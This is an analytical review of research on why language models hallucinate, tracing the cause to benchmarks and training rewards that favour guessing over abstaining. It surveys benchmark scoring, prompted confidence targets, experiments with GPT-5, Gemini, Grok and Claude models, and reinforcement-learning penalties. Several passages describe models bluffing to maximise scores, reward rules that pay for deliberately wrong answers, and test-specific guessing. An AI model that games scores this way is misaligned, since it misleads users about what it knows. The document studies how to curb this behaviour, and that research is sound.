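The second half of the argument is about why later training has not done so, and it starts from a short proof. Suppose a model has a finite list of possible responses to a question, and the grader will give 1 point to at least one of them and 0 to any abstention. The model can't identify which response will earn the point, but it can assign each a probability of doing so. Since at least one response is right, these probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Giving that response earns more than 0 on average, however small its probability, so abstaining is never the best choice.

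Binary grading corresponds to an examination with L = 0, where the break-even probability is zero. Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The result also applies to models that can search the web, since a guess can still earn marks when the search finds nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the first paper, says that better models will not remove the incentive, because some real questions have no answer that anyone can find.

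The proof shows that guessing raises the expected score, but not by how much. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would add fewer than three correct answers on average. On four-option questions, 1,000 blind guesses would add about 250. A developer who chose models by their scores would have a strong reason to favour guessing on multiple-choice tests, but a much weaker one on questions about obscure facts, unless the model had partial knowledge of those facts.

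### Ten benchmarks, nine without credit for abstaining

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining.

| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Agreement with a reference answer in mathematics | Omni-MATH, hardest level of MATH | None |
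| Multiple choice or agreement with a reference answer | BBH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Compliance with instructions about form | IFEval | None |
| Software repair passes its tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Some |

Kalai and colleagues infer from WildBench's rating guide that even this benchmark could score "I don't know" below a partly invented answer. The guide gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user in any meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors. Kalai and colleagues did not test how the graders actually rate abstentions.

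The survey is good evidence about the best-known benchmarks of that time, but it is small, and abstention makes little sense for some of the tasks. An IFEval question may ask for a summary of more than 300 words without commas, which a model has no obvious reason to decline. One of the four leaderboards also takes its five tests from a collection of hundreds, a few of which credit "I don't know". A question in one of these describes a Christian and a Muslim both running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

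Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrong with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated, even though all its answers were false.

### Confidence targets and open rubrics

The 2025 paper proposes adding an instruction to each benchmark question to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a stated probability t, the confidence target, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a target of 75%, the paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. With a target of zero, the instruction is to make a best guess.

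The *Nature* version uses the broader term "open rubric" for any question that includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. In its experiment, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t. As with credit for blanks in examinations, this creates the same incentive as a penalty of L for errors, with t = L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues chose credit over a penalty because they find it simpler to understand. People can respond differently to equivalent rules, but a small trial of the penalty wording suggested that the models performed similarly under both.

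Error penalties were already common in research on hallucination, but most of that work did not tell the model about them. The 2025 paper gives two reasons to state the penalty in the prompt. First, developers are unlikely to agree on one correct penalty, since the harm of an error depends on the question, the use and the user. Second, if the penalty is hidden, no single model can score best under every possible penalty unless it is always right. A model that abstains more will do better under a high penalty, while one that guesses more will do better under a low penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can adjust and score best under both. The paper calls this ability behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

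The paper cites examinations such as India's NEET and the old SAT as precedents because they told candidates how errors would count. Some prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave models a much harsher rule than these exams did. They deducted 100 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues also want these instructions added to existing benchmarks, not only to new hallucination tests. They contrast hallucination with a minor fault, opening too many responses with "Certainly". One new test could correct that fault, because dropping the word does not lower a model's scores on other tests. Abstaining does lower scores on tests with binary grading, so a developer who improved a model's score on one hallucination test could lose points on many others.

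### A consistency check on four models

The *Nature* experiment tested whether different scoring rules would favour a consistency check, a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. For the consistency check, each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

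The table gives the average score per question without the check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
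| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When L = 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns together give the share of wrong answers. The check cut errors from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also lost some right answers, because a model may abstain when its first answer was right and its second was wrong. Only this loss affects the score under binary grading, so the check lowered all four scores.

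A modest penalty for wrong answers reverses that result, whether or not anyone tells the model about it. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The check therefore raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 10/19 of a point, or about 0.5. For the other three models, the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4.

With L = 1 and no check, describing the scoring rule in the prompt raised all four models' scores. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this helped about as much as running the check without describing the rule.

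In the condition with a stated rubric and L = 0, the researchers told the models never to abstain, so they replaced the usual check with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Ordinary accuracy rose by one or two points, which shows that choosing between two answers works slightly better than giving one. It is not evidence that a model can reduce hallucination by abstaining without losing accuracy. Kalai and colleagues could fairly reply that a system can switch between the two checks only if it knows the rule. Both checks also need three responses from the model for each question instead of one, and the scores don't account for this extra computation.

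At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all but one case, but they evidently did not abstain enough.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

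The paper's clearest example compares two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions, first with no rubric and then with a prompt to guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rubric not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rubric not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

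Without a rubric, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With the old SAT penalty of a quarter of a point, GPT-5-mini would score 10.8 out of 100 and o4-mini 1.4. OpenAI's 2025 post reports another run, in which GPT-5-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

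GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the prompt told it to guess. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100, getting about 6 more right and 56 more wrong. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right only about 9% of the time on the questions it had first declined. At that rate, abstaining was sensible under any penalty above a tenth of a point for a wrong answer, but under binary grading, its score rose from 16.0% to 21.8% when it guessed.

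### Do benchmarks cause the guessing?

The experiment shows which technique a scorer would favour, but not that developers would produce more reliable models if leaderboards changed their rules. Kalai and colleagues have no before-and-after comparison for benchmarks like the one researchers could make of candidates' behaviour when Chile dropped its penalty for wrong answers. They rely instead on the claim that developers use scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods. That is plausible, but OpenAI itself concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

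GPT-5-mini is also some evidence against a strong version of the argument. OpenAI released this more cautious model even though it answered fewer questions correctly on one benchmark, SimpleQA, than the older o4-mini.

*Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum *LessWrong*, raises the same difficulty more generally. Its author asks why the leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their scores keep rising, if developers train them to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 the birthday question, neither invented a date. DeepSeek's model still gave three wrong dates, but replied that it didn't know the date when the prompt offered that option. The author had read only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, and acknowledged that the rest might answer such questions.

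The *Nature* version partly answers this objection. It agrees that hallucination has fallen substantially and that many techniques reduce it, but argues that the loss of accuracy discourages developers from adopting them. On this account, binary grading slows progress but does not prevent it. This claim is easier to defend and more modest than the title of the 2025 paper might suggest.

Another possible cause is that graders make mistakes. During later training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and *Paper close reading* points out that they may reward a convincing falsehood because they don't recognise it as one. A penalty cannot deter errors that the grader misses. Suppose L = 1 and the grader accepts one wrong answer in five. A model with a 40% chance of being right should abstain, but it would gain by guessing, because its expected score would be 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.8) =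 0.04 points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers and that this can encourage hallucination, but their proposal would not fix the problem.

A penalty also cannot deter errors that a model makes with full confidence. The post describes a chatbot that solves a quadratic equation correctly until the last line, where it gets a sign wrong. This is a slip in reasoning rather than a guess, though many people would call it a hallucination. The model is like a misinformed examination candidate, who loses marks under a penalty but had no reason to leave the answer blank.

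Another question in the post is whether developers could train a model to guess only on tests. Something similar seems easy, since one added instruction made GPT-5-mini, otherwise a cautious model, answer nearly everything. A developer who can add such an instruction to a benchmark prompt can gain the points for guessing without making the model bluff in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues would say that this is the purpose of an open rubric, which lets a model distinguish an examination from other settings. But if the remedy is this easy, binary benchmarks may put less pressure on a model's everyday behaviour than the argument assumes. A model might also learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions penalties and continue guessing the rest of the time.

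The post's author also doubted that changing existing benchmarks would work better than adding new ones, and wanted to see evidence for it. Kalai and colleagues support their view that new tests get little attention by citing Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* report, which found that AI researchers had not widely adopted hallucination benchmarks. The papers offer no evidence on whether the people who run the main leaderboards would agree to rescore them.

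Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, according to the *Nature* version. That does not weaken the proof or the experiment, but blaming scoreboards can draw attention away from the developers, who decide which scores to pursue and advertise.

### Real questions come without a stated penalty

Users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstains correctly when a prompt sets the penalty at 3 points may still be unable to judge for itself when a mistake would be serious. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues accept that a benchmark with unstated penalties, fitted to each question, could test this judgement, but they note that assessing different harms is difficult.

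A simpler option is the "net score", which they cite from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets L at 1 for every question. They doubt that the resulting threshold of 50% suits every use but consider it arguably better than the present threshold of zero.

When a prompt states a threshold, a model may abstain more often without applying it. Moon points out that to apply the threshold, the model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and must compare the two. Merely telling a model how to abstain can make it do so more often, so testers who report only abstention rates cannot tell whether it used the threshold. OpenAI is optimistic that models can learn their limits, and argues that this may even be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate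 how likely its answer is to be right.

Users may also prefer a doubtful answer to none. Many would lose patience with an assistant that declined 63% of their questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, even if nearly all of those abstentions were wise. If developers select models partly by what users like, new benchmark rules would not remove this pressure to guess. The evidence for such a preference is indirect. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) measured how methods for reducing hallucination affected ten benchmarks of general ability, and found that two tests of open-ended chat, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, were the most sensitive. But the study's own method preserved the scores on both, with shorter answers on AlpacaEval. This suggests that reducing false claims need not make responses less appealing, at least to the language models that judge these two tests.

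Many real requests also fit poorly into a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know". A biography may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories a "false trichotomy" but defend them as an improvement on two. Like the "don't know" box on a medical student's progress test, the scheme gives no credit for partial knowledge. If asked for Kalai's birthday, a model that knew only that he was born in the autumn would have to name a date or score no higher than a model that knew nothing.

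## Training and testing language models with penalties for wrong answers

A model that is told about a penalty may not act on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, after telling them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that "I don't know" would score 0. On 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing examination, none ever abstained, although 6% to 36% of their answers were wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 25, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time scores −56 on 100 questions.

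Some models did respond to penalties on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100. On a school arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 described the wording as ambiguous, wrote "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then gave a wrong answer. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 responded better to a stated threshold, though still not enough.

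Developers can instead apply the penalty during training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a grader gives each answer a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is number-right scoring. To penalize errors, developers can instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. The break-even probability is then the same as it is for an examination candidate.

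### A fixed penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set L at 1 and compared the result with training that penalised abstentions as heavily as errors. They used GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the group contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If most of the group is right, abstentions score below average and become less likely.

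The table gives results for the model Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions, with and without documents to consult.

| Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstentions count as errors | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Abstentions earn 0 | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstentions count as errors | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
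| Abstentions earn 0 | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When given documents, the model that could abstain freely gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model that could not. It therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.27 points, close to the old SAT's quarter of a point. If the two models' other answers were much the same, only about 21% of the answers it withheld would have been right, so most of its abstentions were sensible at L = 1.

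It still answered too often on the hardest set, MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts. Without documents, it got 8% of the questions right and 16% wrong, so it would have scored better by abstaining every time.

### One model for each penalty

A fixed penalty gives a fixed attitude to risk. *Honesty over Accuracy* therefore trained a separate copy of a model for each of several penalties, a method it calls Reinforced Hesitation. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions:

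| Penalty L in training | Break-even probability | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The last column is a weak test of judgement, because the model trained without a penalty already exceeds 83%. A better test is that model's accuracy on the problems the others declined. It got 34% right on those the L = 1 model mostly declined, and 75% on those the L = 10 model mostly declined. Both figures are below the relevant break-even probability, so abstaining was the better choice on average.

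The method also worked on medical examination questions from the MedMCQA collection, but the model answered few of them when trained with a penalty. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty got half the questions right. With L = 5, it answered only 7% of them and got 87% of those right, which earns about 1.6 points per 100 questions. With L = 10, it abstained on more than 99%, so few people would have a use for it. That abstention rate is consistent with the break-even probability of 91%, which is higher than the accuracy any of the medical versions achieved on the questions they answered.

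Using several models is awkward because someone has to train them all and choose between them. One way to combine them is to run the most cautious model first and pass any question it declines to the next. On MATH, this method got 90% of questions right and 10% wrong, with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. The error rate was nearly as high as the unpenalised model's alone, because that model came last and answered every remaining question.

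### Models that ignored the target

A single model that adjusted to a confidence target in the prompt would be more convenient. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one with a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a target t at random between 0 and 1, stated it and the scoring rule in the prompt, and deducted t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

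The model learned to abstain more often, but regardless of the target. It abstained even at a target of zero, where a wrong guess carried no penalty, and was still overconfident at the highest targets. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many different targets at once.

*Honesty over Accuracy* had only slightly more success with a single model. It drew the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. The model also did slightly worse than one trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five. This is what one would expect if training had mostly averaged the penalties. If a model ignores the penalty in the prompt, training with varying penalties rewards exactly the same behaviour as training with their average.

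### How the penalty cancels out

He, He and colleagues (2026) found a more specific cause in how GRPO calculates the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*).

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving six wrong answers and two abstentions. With L = 1, a target of 50%, each wrong answer earns −1 and each abstention earns 0. The average reward is −0.75, so an abstention is 0.75 above average and a wrong answer is 0.25 below. With L = 9, a target of 90%, both differences are nine times as large, but so is the standard deviation, and dividing by it cancels the change.

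| | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of an error | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Abstention, without the division | +0.75 | +6.75 |
| Error, without the division | −0.25 | −2.25 |

The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the answers gets the higher reward, each of those answers has an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ), and each of the others has an advantage of −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Neither formula contains the penalty. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

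The penalty has an effect only when a group contains right answers, errors and abstentions. In a group with two right answers, four errors and two abstentions, for example, the advantage of an abstention rises from 0.30 at L = 1 to 0.89 at L = 9. Such groups were rare in He and colleagues' training runs and became rarer. Doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem.

TruthRL used the same division, so in most groups a penalty of 5 or 10 would probably have had much the same effect as its penalty of 1. Its results are good evidence for treating abstentions differently from errors, but they provide little evidence about how large the penalty should be.

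### Removing the division

To fix the problem, He and colleagues first leave out the division. Without it, questions with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty grows steeply as the target approaches 100%. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b. With b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t, so at a target of 90% the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9 instead of 1 and −9. An error still loses nine times what a right answer earns, and the break-even probability stays at 90%. They raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties start at full size and become milder.

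As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by Explicit Risk Thresholding, by TruthRL and with ordinary binary rewards hardly changed.

With a 90% target, the model's accuracy was 81%, so about one answer in five was wrong, roughly twice as many as the target allows. The model has learned to be more cautious when the target is higher, but users can't rely on it to reach the target accuracy.

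The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the model could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly, and its average mark across ten targets was below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A 30-billion-parameter model also scored below zero on this test. But the larger model met every target on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, even though it got only 27% of them right when told to answer everything. A model may be able to detect a faulty calculation more easily than a wrong name recalled from memory.

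The evidence for He and colleagues' diagnosis is fairly strong, because putting the division back made the model insensitive to the target again. But removing the division is not enough on its own. With b fixed at 1, the model also failed to distinguish the targets. With b fixed at 0, it distinguished them, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

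The division also cannot explain the weak response in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which used a variant of GRPO that omits it. The weak response may be partly because training stopped too early: the paper's single model trained for 150 steps, while He and colleagues' settings imply nearly 600. The model was also trained on problems it could nearly always solve, which left few chances to learn when to abstain.

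### Training models to state their confidence

If a model states its confidence, the user can choose a confidence threshold for accepting the answer after seeing it. This approach is the language-model version of certainty-based marking, and a short calculation relates it to the penalties above.

Suppose a model states confidence c, and a program keeps its answer only if c is at least t. A right answer that the program keeps earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and a rejected answer earns nothing. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives

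- right answer: 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c².

This reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. Training with it in effect prepares a model for every confidence target at once, without showing any of them in the prompt. Wu and colleagues turned to this approach after including targets in the prompt failed. Their 4-billion-parameter model was trained only on mathematics, but its confidence estimates on SimpleQA were about as accurate as those of the much larger Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

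*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same reward under the name RLCR. If the model truthfully states its probability p of being right, which the Brier rule rewards, its expected reward is p². The answer most likely to be right therefore has the highest expected reward, and the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to judge.

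The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration gap | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration gap on six other tests |
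|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration gap with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. That is about half the 40-point gap before training, but still too large for a user to rely on an 80% confidence threshold.

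### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The reward has to be chosen carefully, because some proper scoring rules give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier rule alone, an answer with a 50% chance of being right loses 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero loses nothing. Students in examinations avoid doing this because they also want the marks for right answers. In training, the extra point for a right answer has to outweigh the incentive to answer wrongly, and it may be too small.

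*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards have this fault and tests them on small models. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. An honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only when the chance of being right is above the value in the second column.

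| Reward | An attempt pays above | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0% | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers and Brier rule | 0% | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier rule | 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right answers and logarithmic rule | 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier rule only | Never, short of certainty | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts, but they also depended on the material. Doubling the Brier rule did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to zero on another.

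Some of these models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. An examiner might reasonably call that an abstention, and the doubled Brier rule has the same 50% threshold as a penalty of 1. But nobody chose that threshold, and a developer who expected a best guess with an honest probability would get no guess.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. These generally made the model more or less confident, as intended. One of the rewards that encourage caution gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Apart from a small constant, this is the rule that Karlsson and Lunander tried on Swedish statistics students. This reward corrected the model's overconfidence on one set of mathematics problems, but on another set it reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, so training a model to be more cautious may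 also make it answer fewer questions correctly.

### Stated confidence or a direct decision?

*Honesty over Accuracy* compared the two approaches on the same MATH problems. It trained a model with the RLCR reward and discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the break-even probability. It then compared the remaining answers with those of the model trained for the same penalty. At L = 1 the results were close. At L = 10 both models gave wrong answers on just under 3% of the problems, but the model trained for that penalty got 63% right and the RLCR model got 43% right.

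A possible reason is that models state their confidence in coarse steps. RLCR's results were almost identical at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between the two. He and colleagues found that their own RLCR model stated confidence only in multiples of 10%. The three-level confidence scale used in medical schools has the same limitation.

In He and colleagues' comparison, RLCR earned more marks at 4 billion parameters, and their direct method earned more at 30 billion. Stated confidence leaves the decision to the user, who may know how much a mistake would matter only after reading the answer. A direct decision is simpler for a program that has to act on the reply without anyone checking it.

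### AA-Omniscience and the net score

The best-documented public test with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models have no access to search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

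The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1. Partly correct answers, such as 25 where the exact figure is 24.8, score zero. Rounding is therefore no riskier than abstaining for a model that is unsure of the decimal.

Anthropic's "net score" makes the same subtraction. A model that always abstains scores zero on both measures. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy.

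Scores have risen a great deal since then. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Values marked "about" in the table are calculated from the two formulas, and the rest are the company's published figures.

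| Model | Right | Wrong | Omniscience Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | about 49% | about −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | about 39% | about 0 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but mainly because it gets more questions right. When it doesn't get a question right, it is more likely than the older model to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. The questions the newer model doesn't get right are probably harder, which may make its errors harder to notice. Even so, a rising index does not by itself show that models have become better at abstaining when they can't answer correctly.

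The hallucination rate can also mislead in the opposite direction. An apparently earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows little can reach such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer correctly. The index is harder to inflate this way because a model needs right answers to score above zero.

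### How far leaderboards have changed

The clearest change is in Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models, which combines several benchmarks into one score. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks to Harder Business Tests* reports that version 4.0 dropped three tests, including MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience among others. MMLU-Pro was one of the nine benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey that gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who want to rank highly now have some reason to discourage guessing. However, the title suggests that the company replaced the old tests chiefly because models were close to full marks on them.

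Kalai and colleagues asked for established benchmarks to state a penalty, whereas AA-Omniscience is a new test with only a general instruction to be careful. A study by He and colleagues came closer by adding numerical targets to existing benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but this was for an experiment, not a public ranking.
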